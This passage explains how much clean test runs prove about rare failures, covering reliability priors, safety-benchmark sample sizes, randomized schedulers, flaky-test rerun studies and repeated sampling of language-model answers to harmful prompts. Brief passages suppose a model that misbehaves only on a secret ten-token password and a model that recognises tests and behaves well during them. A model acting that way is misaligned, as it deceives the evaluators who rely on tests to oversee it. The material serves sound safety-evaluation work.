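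The method gives much less assurance when future use far exceeds testing, as it does for a popular AI model. With P = 0.5, 3,000 clean runs and a million future ones, the worst-case chance of no failure is 50.6%. The uniform prior gives 0.3%, but 50 of the 50.6 percentage points come from the assessor's initial belief in perfection, and the 3,000 runs add only about half a point. The worst q here is about one in 154,000, and 3,000 runs would miss a failure that rare 98% of the time.

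Clean runs are still useful here because they rule out high failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo consider flight software that is 90% likely to be perfect but would otherwise fail on one flight in a hundred. Even so, the average risk is one failure per thousand flights, which no regulator would accept. A few hundred clean flights would make the one-in-a-hundred failure rate much less likely, without anyone having to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion.

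A worst-case assumption is conservative only for the prediction it was chosen for. In the example with P = 0.5 and equal numbers of past and future runs, the worst-case q implies a 71% probability that the software is perfect. A smaller q would leave that probability barely above 50%, so 71% isn't a safe lower limit. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to cases with some failures and to more detailed prior beliefs, and gives the same warning in general form. It also cites earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions considerably. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives limits on the failure rate after clean tests, allowing for the assessor's doubts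 about independence.

The hardest part is justifying P. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) confine "possibly perfect" software to systems that are simple enough, and accept that nobody can be certain of perfection. A large language model is not simple in that sense. Perfection may not even be possible, because the usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, any text within the length limit could appear, so P should be zero for a behaviour that consists of producing a certain text. An assessor could replace perfection with a failure rate too low to matter, but would still need evidence for that rate.

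### The evidential ceiling of a clean benchmark

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs asks how much a clean result on a safety benchmark should change someone's mind. Most of these benchmarks are fixed sets of harmful requests, and a clean result means the model gave no harmful answers.

Kaur compares two positive rates: an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio for n harmless answers is the probability of that result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

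Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The new odds of elevated risk are the prior odds multiplied by Λ, so a smaller Λ is stronger evidence of safety. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. A clean benchmark result reaches that ceiling when n is as large as the budget allows.

To bring Λ down to some target τ, the tester takes logarithms and solves for n:

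n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

With r = 0.5, halving the odds of elevated risk takes 138 clean answers if the elevated rate is 1%, and 13,862 if it is 0.01%. Even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Setting r to zero compares the elevated rate with complete absence and gives the familiar formula for clean runs. This cuts n by about half, but n still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

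The target can be based on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the odds of elevated risk must fall by a factor of 100 before release makes sense. That takes 915 clean answers if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur finds that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. But the comparison ignores which rate the evidence favours. At the elevated rate the tester should expect about five harmful answers, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. The result also concerns only how common the behaviour is. Kaur agrees that one reproduced example is far more conclusive than any number of clean runs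 about whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all.

Kaur then applied the formulas to eight widely used evaluation suites. For five of them, the table shows how likely a clean result would be if the model had the stated harm rate.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result at a rate of 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
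| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence, and none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59% across the suites, and reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

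The audit is a calculation from suite sizes and assumed harm rates, not a test of any model. It also treats every suite as a measure of harmful answers, although XSTest checks whether models wrongly refuse safe requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges both points.

Real suites probably provide less evidence than the table suggests, because many prompts are variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, Kaur's approximate correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then provide about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts.

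### When the tester knows a minimum detection rate

All these difficulties arise because the failure rate could be arbitrarily small. They disappear if the tester knows that the failure, when present, occurs in each trial with probability at least f > 0. A system with the failure then passes n independent trials with probability at most (1 − f)^n. The tester can make this probability as small as necessary by running more trials, so clean runs become evidence that the failure is absent.

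Voas, Michael and Miller (1993), in *Confidently Assessing a Zero Probability of Software Failure*, proposed using a minimum failure rate. If any fault in a program would cause failures at or above a known rate, a long test without failures supports the claim that the program has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo describe this approach but object that engineers usually can't demonstrate the minimum, because it is hard to rule out faults with lower rates by experiment when they would rarely cause a failure during it.

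For one kind of bug, the minimum probability that a run will expose it can be proved instead of measured. Many programs run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at once. The operating system decides which thread goes next, and some bugs appear only when the threads run in an unusual order. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues replaced the operating system's choices with random ones whose probabilities they knew.

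They classify bugs by depth, the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger the bug. Suppose one thread checks that an object exists and then uses it, while another thread deletes the object. The program crashes only if the deletion comes after the check and before the use. These two constraints give the bug a depth of 2.

To look for bugs of depth d, the scheduler works as follows.

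1. It gives every thread a random priority.
2. It picks d − 1 random steps at which the running thread will drop to a lower priority than any of the starting ones.
3. It always runs the highest-priority thread that is not waiting for something.

In the example, the scheduler triggers the crash if the deleting thread starts with the lowest priority and the other thread drops below it between the check and the use. With t threads, the first event has probability 1/t. With k steps in the program, the second has probability at least 1/k. Burckhardt and colleagues proved the general result that each run finds a bug of depth d with probability at least

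1 / (t × k^(d − 1))

With 2 threads, 100 steps and a bug of depth 2, each run has at least a 1 in 200 chance of triggering the bug. If such a bug exists, the chance of 598 clean runs in a row is below 5%, so that result excludes it at 95% confidence.

Prior beliefs still affect the probability of absence, but enough clean runs can now outweigh them. A tester who thought there was a 10% chance that the program was free of such bugs should raise that to about 69% after 598 clean runs, and to about 98% after 1,196. Without a known minimum failure rate, a skeptic can always explain further clean runs by proposing a lower rate.

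The experiments also show that ordinary repetition can mislead. The researchers ran PBZIP2, a file-compression program with a known bug, a million times under heavy load without a failure. From that result, the rule of three would put the failure rate below three in a million. The randomized scheduler triggered the same bug in 70% of runs, far above its proven minimum of about one in 10,000. The million clean runs showed only that the failure was rare under ordinary scheduling.

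The guarantee covers only bugs up to a chosen depth, on the inputs the tester supplies, and the required number of runs rises steeply. At depth 3, the small program with 2 threads and 100 steps needs about 60,000 clean runs. For the Firefox browser, in which the researchers counted 12 threads and about 3 million relevant steps, excluding a bug of depth 2 would take about 108 million clean runs.

The guarantee also depends on the scheduler controlling everything that affects the order of events. Gao (2022), in *Probabilistic Testing for Weak Memory Concurrency*, notes that the guarantee fails under weak memory, where one thread's memory operations can appear to other threads in a different order from the one in the program. Detection can fall below the guaranteed rate even without weak memory. Burckhardt and colleagues measured a rate of 49.2% over a million runs of one benchmark program,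 against a guaranteed 50%. The shortfall is small but much too large to be chance, so the scheduler they ran must have differed somewhat from the one in the proof.

### Is there a minimum for model behaviour?

A language model does have a guaranteed minimum detection rate, but it is too low to be useful. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt is a particular ten-token password, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A random ten-token prompt will match the password with probability 1 in 10^50, so nobody could do enough runs to make use of that minimum.

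Burckhardt and colleagues faced the same problem at first. A program with t threads and k steps can run in roughly t^k different orders, and if only one of them triggers the bug, no random scheduler can guarantee a better chance of finding it than 1 in t^k. Their guarantee became useful because real bugs tend to have low depth, meaning that they need only a few ordering constraints, whatever the rest of the program does. Nobody seems to have found an equivalent of depth for the behaviour of language models. It would have to imply that any model with a certain dangerous tendency exhibits that tendency at some minimum rate in a test that is practical to run.

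The measured rates give little reason to expect such a minimum from ordinary prompting. Small changes to the input shifted the rates sharply in both Anthropic's replays and Angell and colleagues' work, so a model may be capable of a behaviour and still show it at a negligible rate under the conditions the tester happened to choose.

A tester can set a minimum rate by definition, for example by saying that a model "has" a behaviour only if it appears in at least one answer in a thousand. But calling the behaviour absent then only restates the upper limit on its rate.

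A more promising approach is to measure how well a test works on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur recommends this check, called a positive control. Suppose a team of experts spends a week on each attempt to draw the behaviour out of such a reference model, and 90% of the attempts succeed. If the same procedure would also succeed 90% of the time on any other model with the capability, two independent attempts on such a model would both fail only 1% of the time. Each week counts as one trial, however many prompts the team sends, because the team adapts each prompt to the previous answers.

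The measurement must also include acceptably safe models. If the procedure draws out harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark distinguishing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the procedure succeeds equally often against both, a clean attempt is no evidence of safety. Kaur found that developers often build reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on those models.

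Even a well-measured positive control establishes a detection rate only for the reference model. Applying that rate to the model under test needs its own justification, because that model may hide the behaviour better or require a different approach. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would be especially hard to catch. If the true detection rate for such a model were 20% per attempt instead of 90%, the chance of missing the behaviour in both attempts would be 64%, not 1%.

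## Rerun experiments on flaky software tests

Software researchers have large collections of tests that have failed at least once without any change to the code. They can run such a test thousands of times, check whether the clean-run arithmetic would have caught the failure, and often read the code to learn why it fails. The arithmetic is valid only if the failure rate is constant and the runs are independent. Some flaky tests nearly meet both conditions, but many don't.

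### Python tests run 400 times each

Gruber and colleagues collected 876,186 tests from 22,352 open-source Python projects and ran each one 400 times, half in a fixed order and half in random orders. They divided each set of 200 runs into ten blocks of 20. The runs in a block followed one another on the same machine, and the blocks ran hours apart on different machines.

Some 7,571 tests both passed and failed. The largest group, 4,461 tests, changed results only when the test order changed. Another 2,158 changed between blocks but never within one, suggesting a problem with the machine or its setup, such as a package that had failed to install. Only 952 gave different results in the same order within a single block. A tester who reran everything in one order, on one machine, in one sitting would have seen no variation in 87% of the flaky tests.

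Gruber and colleagues then worked out how many runs it takes to expose a flaky test. Suppose a test passes with probability P and fails with probability F, and the test runner skips it the rest of the time. The chance that n independent runs include at least one pass and at least one failure is

U(n) = 1 − (1 − F)^n − (1 − P)^n + (1 − P − F)^n

The first subtracted term is the chance of no failure, and the second is the chance of no pass. Both count the case in which the runner skips every run, so the last term adds that case back once. The "statistical number of reruns" is the smallest n for which U(n) exceeds the chosen confidence. For a test that fails 2% of the time and otherwise passes, the chance of no pass is negligible after a few runs, so 95% confidence requires 149 runs, the same number that the ordinary formula for clean runs gives.

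The figure of 170 runs is for the median of the 952 tests, whereas for most of the same tests one rerun was enough to show that a failure had been flaky. The numbers differ so much because the tester needs to see opposite results. After a failure, a single pass shows that the outcome varies, and a test with a 2% failure rate passes its next run 98% of the time. If the first run passes, the tester has to wait for a failure, which is rare. Anyone looking for evidence that a failure is absent is in this second situation and needs many more runs.

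Even 170 is too low for flaky tests in general, because it comes only from tests that had already failed. A test with a failure rate of one in a thousand has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 200 runs, so most such tests were left out of the calculation. One that failed once would have been included with an estimated rate of 0.5%, which requires 598 runs rather than the 2,995 required at its true rate.

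The data contain signs of these missing tests. The discovery of new flaky tests had slowed only slightly after 150 fixed-order runs. Exposing 80% of the 952 flaky tests that Gruber and colleagues found would take 472 runs at 95% confidence. They estimated that 200 runs had found at least 61% of the tests that are flaky in a fixed order, assuming that the undiscovered ones fail about as often as the discovered ones. But the undiscovered ones probably fail less often, which is the most likely reason they were missed.

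Only about one test in 920 turned out to be flaky in a fixed order, so a randomly chosen test was very unlikely to be flaky in this way even before anyone ran it. After 170 passes, its chance of being flaky in this way was below 5%.

The figure of 170 also depends on the assumption that runs are independent. Gruber and colleagues considered this more plausible because they had already excluded the infrastructure failures, which came in bulk. If they had kept those failures, the formula would have given 29 runs as enough to expose a test that failed throughout one block and passed in the other nine, even if all 29 were on a machine where it never failed.

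The rule of three also misleads for order-dependent tests, but for a different reason. If such a test passes 200 times in a fixed order, the rule puts its failure rate below 1.5%. With random orders, the median test in this group needed 31 runs for 95% confidence, which implies that its less common result turned up in about 9% of runs. Most of these tests (3,168) always passed when they ran alone and failed only if an earlier test had left state behind.

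### The same test alone and in its suite

When a test fails in a suite, developers often rerun that test on its own because this is faster than rerunning the whole suite. Lam and colleagues measured how well this works in Java projects. They ran the test suites of 44 modules 4,000 times each, using up to 21 test orders. They split the runs into 40 batches of 100 and used a new virtual machine for each batch. They found 107 flaky tests in 26 of the modules, then ran each of those tests alone another 4,000 times.

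When the tests ran in their suites, their median failure rate was below 0.5%, and the lowest was a single failure in 4,000 runs. In the isolated runs, only 50 of the 107 tests both passed and failed. Four failed every time, and 53 never failed.

One of those 53 came from Apache Dubbo, a tool that lets programs call one another over a network. It failed in 10% of suite runs and passed all 4,000 isolated runs. A developer who had only the isolated runs would calculate that its failure rate was at most 3/4,000, or 0.075%. The rate in the suite was more than 130 times that limit. Luck can't account for the difference, because a test that fails independently 10% of the time has about a 1 in 10^183 chance of passing 4,000 runs in a row.

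The limit of 0.075% is still valid for the isolated test, but it doesn't apply to the suite, which is what developers run before a release. This test was probably one of seven in the experiment that always failed in some orders and always passed in others. If so, 10% was the share of runs that used a bad order, and no single order had a 10% failure rate.

Other tests failed far more often alone than in company. The table gives some of the largest differences.

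| What the test checks | Failure rate in the suite | Failure rate alone | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listing of network ports (Dubbo) | 10.0% | 0% | Probably test order |
| Writing to a search database | 11.4% | 0% | Time limit |
| A retry after a delay | 10.9% | 39.1% | Slower start without earlier tests |
| Memory use of a sandbox | 0.6% | 57.1% | No shared objects to reuse |
| Logging of slow parallel searches | 0.8% | 68.2% | No threads to reuse |

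The retry test must finish within 1.5 seconds. Java compiles code into a faster form once it has run a few times, so tests that run earlier in the suite can speed up later ones. When the retry test runs alone, it doesn't have this speedup and often takes too long. In the suite, its failure rate ranged from zero to 20.1%, depending on the order of the tests.

Of the 50 tests that were flaky both in the suite and alone, 28 failed more often alone, 19 failed less often alone, and three failed equally often. So a developer can't assume that running a test alone makes a failure easier or harder to see. Lam and colleagues recommend running the suite to find flaky tests and running tests alone to debug them, since a test that fails alone tends to fail more often that way.

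The order of tests within the suite also affected how often they failed. Lam and colleagues compared failure rates across orders for the 98 tests that had run in more than two orders. For 70 of these tests, the rates differed significantly at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about five such results.

Some of the differences may have had other causes, because most orders ran in only one batch, and therefore on one virtual machine at one time. The finding that half of the tests failed in no more than 19% of their orders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a test that fails once in 4,000 runs can fail in only one order, whatever the reason.

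### Failures that come in bursts

A burst is a series of consecutive failures of the same test. If each run of a test had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, the test would seldom fail twice in a row, even in 4,000 runs. Lam and colleagues studied 107 tests and found that the longest burst was five failures or fewer for 88% of them and seven or fewer for 91%. The other ten tests had bursts of at least 49 failures, and seven of those tests failed 100 times in a row, the most a batch allowed.

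Lam and colleagues suggest rerunning a failed test at most five times, half the number they report for Google, because the next five reruns would expose hardly any more tests as flaky. The ten tests with very long bursts would still look like real bugs after ten reruns.

Three of those ten tests share a pool of 152 network ports and always passed when run alone. In the suite, each test used up one port per run, so 50 runs used up 150. On the 51st run, two tests took the last two ports and the third failed. From the 52nd run onward, all three failed every time.

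In a batch of 100 runs, two of the tests failed 49 times and the third failed 50 times, although nothing about the failures was random. A tester who stopped after 50 clean suite runs would have reported an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate, when the next run was certain to fail. A tester who used a new machine for every run would never have seen a failure. Fresh machines are the usual way to make runs independent, but they hide any failure that depends on state left by earlier runs.

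Four other tests show that an estimated failure rate can be accurate even when runs are not independent. Each test fills two data structures with random numbers chosen using the current time. Two that Lam and colleagues analysed in detail fail if they start between about 58 minutes 20 seconds and 59 minutes 55 seconds past any hour, a window of 95 seconds. If a run is equally likely to start at any moment, it should fail with probability 95/3,600, or 2.64%. The measured rates were close to this, between 2.72% and 2.95%.

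Successive runs started less than a minute apart, so the failures came three or four at a time. In the suite, each of the two tests averaged 2.7 failures per batch of 100 runs. Because the failures came in bursts of three or four, between a tenth and a third of the batches must have had none. Independent failures at the same rate would have left only about 6% of batches without a failure. Spreading the runs randomly over a day would make these tests' failures independent again without changing the number of runs.

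### Tests that fail together

A test's results can be independent from one run to the next even if the test tends to fail in the same runs as other tests. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects, on machines that rebooted after each run. The data contained 810 flaky tests. They compared the failing runs of each pair of tests within a project and grouped tests whose failing runs overlapped heavily.

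They placed 606 of the 810 tests, or 75%, in 45 such clusters, averaging 13.5 tests each. In one cluster, two login tests failed in the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because the network had refused a connection. If the two had failed independently, the chance of their eight failures falling in the same runs would have been about 1 in 10^27. Network trouble contributed to 25 of the clusters, and outside services or software packages contributed to 14.

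The 75% depends heavily on a few large projects. Four supply 476 of the 606 clustered tests, and 12 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had no clusters that met the researchers' standard. Lam and colleagues studied 14 modules with more than one flaky test, and in six of those the flaky tests never failed in the same run.

Clusters don't affect a limit on one test's failure rate, because that limit depends only on whether the test's own runs are independent. They matter when someone pools clean results from different tests. Suppose 50 tests all rely on one outside server, and the suite passes 60 times. The server had only 60 opportunities to fail, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the chance of a server fault at 5%. Counting all 3,000 test results as independent would give 0.1%, which is too low. Pooling results from benchmark prompts written from one template can cause the same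 error.

### How many reruns rare failures need

*A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* reports one of the few experiments run long enough to measure failures rarer than one in a thousand. It covers Qiskit Terra, the core library of a widely used toolkit for programming quantum computers. The library's tests run on ordinary machines. The researchers ran the full suite 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 years of processor time.

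The researchers found 62 flaky tests among 27,026. The median failure rate of the flaky tests was nine in 10,000, and four had a rate of one in 10,000, the lowest the experiment could detect. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the researchers calculate that 100 independent reruns have a 9.5% chance of exposing the failure and 1,000 reruns have a 63% chance. For a rate of one in 10,000, 100 reruns have a 1% chance. The 170 reruns that were enough for the median flaky Python test would expose a failure in the median flaky Terra test only about 14% of the time.

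A single failure in 10,000 runs also leaves the true failure rate very uncertain. The researchers put the lower end of the 95% interval for that rate at about 1.8 in 100,000. At that lower rate, a tester would need roughly 169,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing a failure.

These calculations assume independence, but there are also direct counts. The same paper cites an earlier analysis of the Java data that Parry and colleagues used, in which 10 reruns exposed about 26% of the flaky tests, 100 exposed 45%, and 1,000 exposed 67%. The other third were exposed only between the 1,000th and 10,000th runs, and the analysis may have missed tests that fail even more rarely.

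The Terra researchers warn that their budgets are probably too optimistic where failures cluster in time. They scheduled 11,000 runs per release and kept the first 10,000 successful ones, to allow for network faults and failed installations. This was reasonable for a controlled measurement of the code, but it excluded some problems of the kind that caused 28% of the flaky tests in the Python data.

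In the Terra data, release 0.45.1 had 21 flaky tests, release 0.45.2 had none, and release 0.45.3 had 18. A test with the median failure rate would pass 10,000 independent runs only about once in 8,000 attempts, so chance would very rarely hide the flakiness of one such test, let alone a whole group. Either the code or the run conditions differed in a way that mattered. Someone who tested only release 0.45.2 would have seen 10,000 clean runs of every test and had no indication that 18 tests would be flaky in the next release.

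In everyday work, developers stop rerunning much sooner. Of the flaky builds that Ge and Zhang found on GitHub Actions, an automated build service, about 71% changed their outcome on the first rerun. If every failure were a brief, independent event in a test that usually passes, the first rerun should have succeeded more often. Network and dependency problems were among the most common causes, and a server that is down may well still be down five minutes later. A build can also contain several jobs, each of which can fail for its own reasons.

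That figure covers only builds that somebody chose to rerun. Nearly 17,000 further builds never showed both outcomes in the same job, and some of them might have if their developers had kept rerunning them. In *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the label "flaky" always depends on how many reruns someone was willing to make. In their sample of 36,241 failures from GitHub Actions, 89% had no later run to compare with.

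### The same tests on other machines

Hardware can change a failure rate even when the code and the test order stay the same. One of the Java tests reads the clock twice and fails if a new second begins between the readings. When the test ran alone, the readings were about 15 milliseconds apart, so the expected failure rate was 1.5%. In the suite, where the code ran faster, the gap was about one millisecond, so the expected rate was 0.1%. The measured rates matched both predictions. A slower processor would widen the gap and raise the failure rate in proportion.

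Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) measured such effects on a larger scale in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*. They ran the test suites of 52 projects 300 times in each of 16 settings. The most generous setting, with four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, exposed 86 flaky tests. The others restricted the processor, memory, disk or network, alone or in combination. All the settings together, including a further set that imitated rented cloud machines, exposed 608 flaky tests.

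Part of that increase came from having many more runs. A better measure is the share of tests whose failure rate differed significantly between the generous setting and a restricted one, which was 46.5% (283 of 608). One test, of a sandbox for running JavaScript, failed in 2 of 300 runs with four cores and 80 of 300 with a tenth of a core. At the four-core rate, a tester would have had about a 13% chance of seeing 300 clean runs and reporting that the failure rate was at most 1%, when it was 27% on the restricted machine.

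The Terra researchers found the same effect by accident. Their first experiments ran more tests in parallel than Qiskit's developers normally do. When the developers pointed this out, the researchers reduced the parallelism, repeated the experiments and saw less flakiness. The lower figure better predicts the flakiness those developers will see, but it would be too low for someone with a busier machine.

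Even tests with a record of failure may stop failing in a new environment. Leal and colleagues took 137 of the Python tests whose results had varied when run in a fixed order and ran each one 100 times on their own hardware. Gruber and colleagues estimated that 110 runs should expose about 80% of such tests on average. The 100 plain reruns exposed 36%, and 100 runs with extra load on the processor and memory exposed 37%. Most of the tests whose flakiness did not reproduce gave the same result every time.

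The comparison is imperfect because the 137 tests were those the researchers could still install and run, and outside services may have changed in the years between the two experiments. But the shortfall is large enough that 100 clean runs on a new machine are weak evidence against a failure someone has already seen elsewhere.

Most of the tests whose failures did reproduce involved randomness or network access. A test that shuffles a deck of cards generates its own variation, so it should fail at about the same rate on any machine, whereas the failure rate of a test that depends on processor speed can vary between machines. The random draws that produce a language model's answer are like the shuffle, while the load on the server that runs the model is more like the processor speed.

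These experiments support the arithmetic within one fixed environment, but they don't justify applying its results to another. The port and clock tests show that leftover files and the time of day can also determine the outcome, so they must be fixed along with the code and the machine. More runs in the same environment lower the limit on the failure rate only for that environment.

Lam and colleagues therefore advise testers to spread a given number of runs over many orders instead of repeating a few orders many times. Spreading out the runs can greatly increase the chance of finding a failure. Suppose a test always fails in one environment out of ten and never fails in the others. A tester who does 4,000 runs in one randomly chosen environment has a 10% chance of finding the failure, but would have a 95% chance with one run in each of 29 randomly chosen environments. To spread runs over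 environments, the tester has to know which features of the environment matter and be able to vary them.

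## Experiments that sample a model's answers many times

A language model's answers vary mainly because the software draws each token at random. Changing the sampling temperature also changes the failure rate, so a series of runs without a failure limits only the failure rate at the temperature used.

### How temperature changes the failure rate

Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

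P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so the software simply picks the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible at the start of an answer. One begins a refusal, and the other begins dangerous instructions and has a logit 6.9 lower. At temperature T, the probability of the unsafe token is 1/(1 + e^(6.9/T)).

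| Temperature | Probability of the unsafe token | Chance that 3,000 runs are all clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.00005 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 99.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

A tester who runs the prompt 3,000 times at T = 0.5 will almost certainly see no failures, and will correctly report a failure rate below 0.1% at that temperature. But a user who sends the same prompt 3,000 times at T = 1 should expect about three responses that give dangerous instructions.

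If the tester knew that a single token was responsible, they could convert the limit from one temperature to the other. The odds of the unsafe token at T = 1 are the square root of its odds at T = 0.5, so a limit of 0.1% at T = 0.5 becomes about 3.1% at T = 1. About 96 clean runs at T = 1 would have given the same limit.

Even that weak conversion fails if an unsafe answer can begin in many ways. Suppose 1,000 tokens could each begin one, each with a logit 10 below the safe token's. Together they have a probability of about two in a million at T = 0.5 and 4.3% at T = 1. The tester would still see 3,000 clean runs at T = 0.5 more than 99% of the time, and the converted limit of 3.1% would be too low. The tester can't infer anything about T = 1 from runs at T = 0.5 without knowing how the unsafe probability is spread over tokens.

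### Settings that remove unlikely tokens

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p.

In the two-token example at T = 1, the safe token has a probability of 99.9%. With top-p set to 0.9, the software keeps only that token, so the failure rate is exactly zero. If users run the model without top-p, their failure rate is one in a thousand, and no number of test runs with top-p at 0.9 would reveal it. Top-k with k = 40 would not have this effect, because the unsafe token is the second most likely and could still be sampled.

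If a developer applies the same cut-off in deployment, the model cannot produce the unsafe token at that point in that answer. But the cut-off depends on the probabilities, which change with the prompt, so a slightly different wording could raise the unsafe token above the cut-off.

### When a higher temperature makes a failure rarer

If the unsafe answer is the model's most likely one, raising the temperature makes it less frequent, so a high-temperature test doesn't show the worst case. Suppose the unsafe token's logit is 2 higher than the safe token's. The model then gives the unsafe answer every time at T = 0, 98% of the time at T = 0.5 and 88% of the time at T = 1.

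A high temperature can also spoil a harmful answer partway through. Usable instructions may need hundreds of sensible tokens in a row, and a high temperature makes each token more likely to be nonsense. The failure rate can therefore rise or fall with temperature, depending on the prompt and on what the tester counts as a failure.

### More answers to the same prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compares a shallow benchmark with much deeper sampling. The method is named after stress tests in which engineers expose electronics to heat or high voltage to bring out faults sooner. It starts from the distinction between breadth and depth that Broadwater also draws in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*.

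The main experiment used about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Four models answered them: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. In the shallow test, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0. In the deep test, it answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

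All four models did fairly well in the shallow test, with average scores from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1, but the deep test found failures in all of them. Broadwater's main example is a pair of models whose shallow scores were almost equal.

| Result at T = 0 | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow score | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful answers (deep test) | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No explicit refusal (deep test) | 0.5% | 14.1% |
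| Gibberish (deep test) | 6.1% | 0% |
| Total failure rate (deep test) | 7.8% | 19.5% |

At these rates, 100,000 queries would produce about 7,800 failures from GPT-OSS and 19,500 from Gemma. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences in reliability.

However, the number of samples can't explain the whole difference. An average over three answers per prompt is less precise than an average over 100, but it isn't systematically higher. The benchmark gives a safe answer one point and an answer without an explicit refusal half a point, so Gemma's rates in the deep test correspond to a score of about 0.88, compared with 0.978 in the shallow test. Chance would very rarely produce such a large gap on the same prompts at the same temperature. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the way the answers were scored.

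Deep sampling is still better at finding individual prompts that sometimes fail. For every model, fewer prompts passed every time in the deep test than in the shallow one. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, three answers will all pass 86% of the time, but 100 answers will all pass less than 1% of the time.

The definition of failure matters as much as the number of samples. Broadwater's broad definition includes gibberish, which makes a model less useful but rarely dangerous, and ethical or academic answers to a harmful request that never explicitly refuse it. Gemma's failure rate is 2.5 times GPT-OSS's under the broad definition, 4.3 times if only harmful answers count, and 11.4 times if gibberish is excluded but answers without an explicit refusal still count.

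The effect of temperature also depends on what counts as a failure. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma stayed roughly level between T = 0 and T = 0.8, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3%. Gibberish accounted for 6.1 percentage points of GPT-OSS's failures at T = 0, so it must have at least halved by T = 0.8. The fall is therefore poor evidence that a higher temperature made the model less harmful.

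The choice of prompts had a larger effect than temperature. In an earlier calibration test with different prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. In the main experiment, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time at T = 0.

Broadwater treats repeated answers as independent but calls this a practical approximation. Shared server conditions, for example, could make answers resemble one another, which would make the estimates less certain than they appear. This concern is greatest at T = 0, where answers differ only because of small variations in how the servers compute them.

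If every prompt gave the same result all 100 times, Gemma's 9,000 answers would be only as informative as 90. Its 19.5% failure rate would then be compatible with a rate from about 12% to 29% on similar prompts. If all 9,000 answers were independent, that range would be less than two percentage points wide.

Broadwater took fewer samples at higher temperatures, expecting failures to be more common there. They weren't in this experiment, so clean prompts at those temperatures provide weaker evidence. A prompt with 20 clean answers at T = 0.8 could still fail up to 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for a prompt with 100 clean answers at T = 0.

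### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen ran a similar experiment for *The Instability of Safety*, with more prompts but fewer answers to each. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures. At each temperature, Larsen used five random seeds, numbers that determine the sequence of random draws. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

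Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. The next table shows this share at a single temperature, when only the seed changed.

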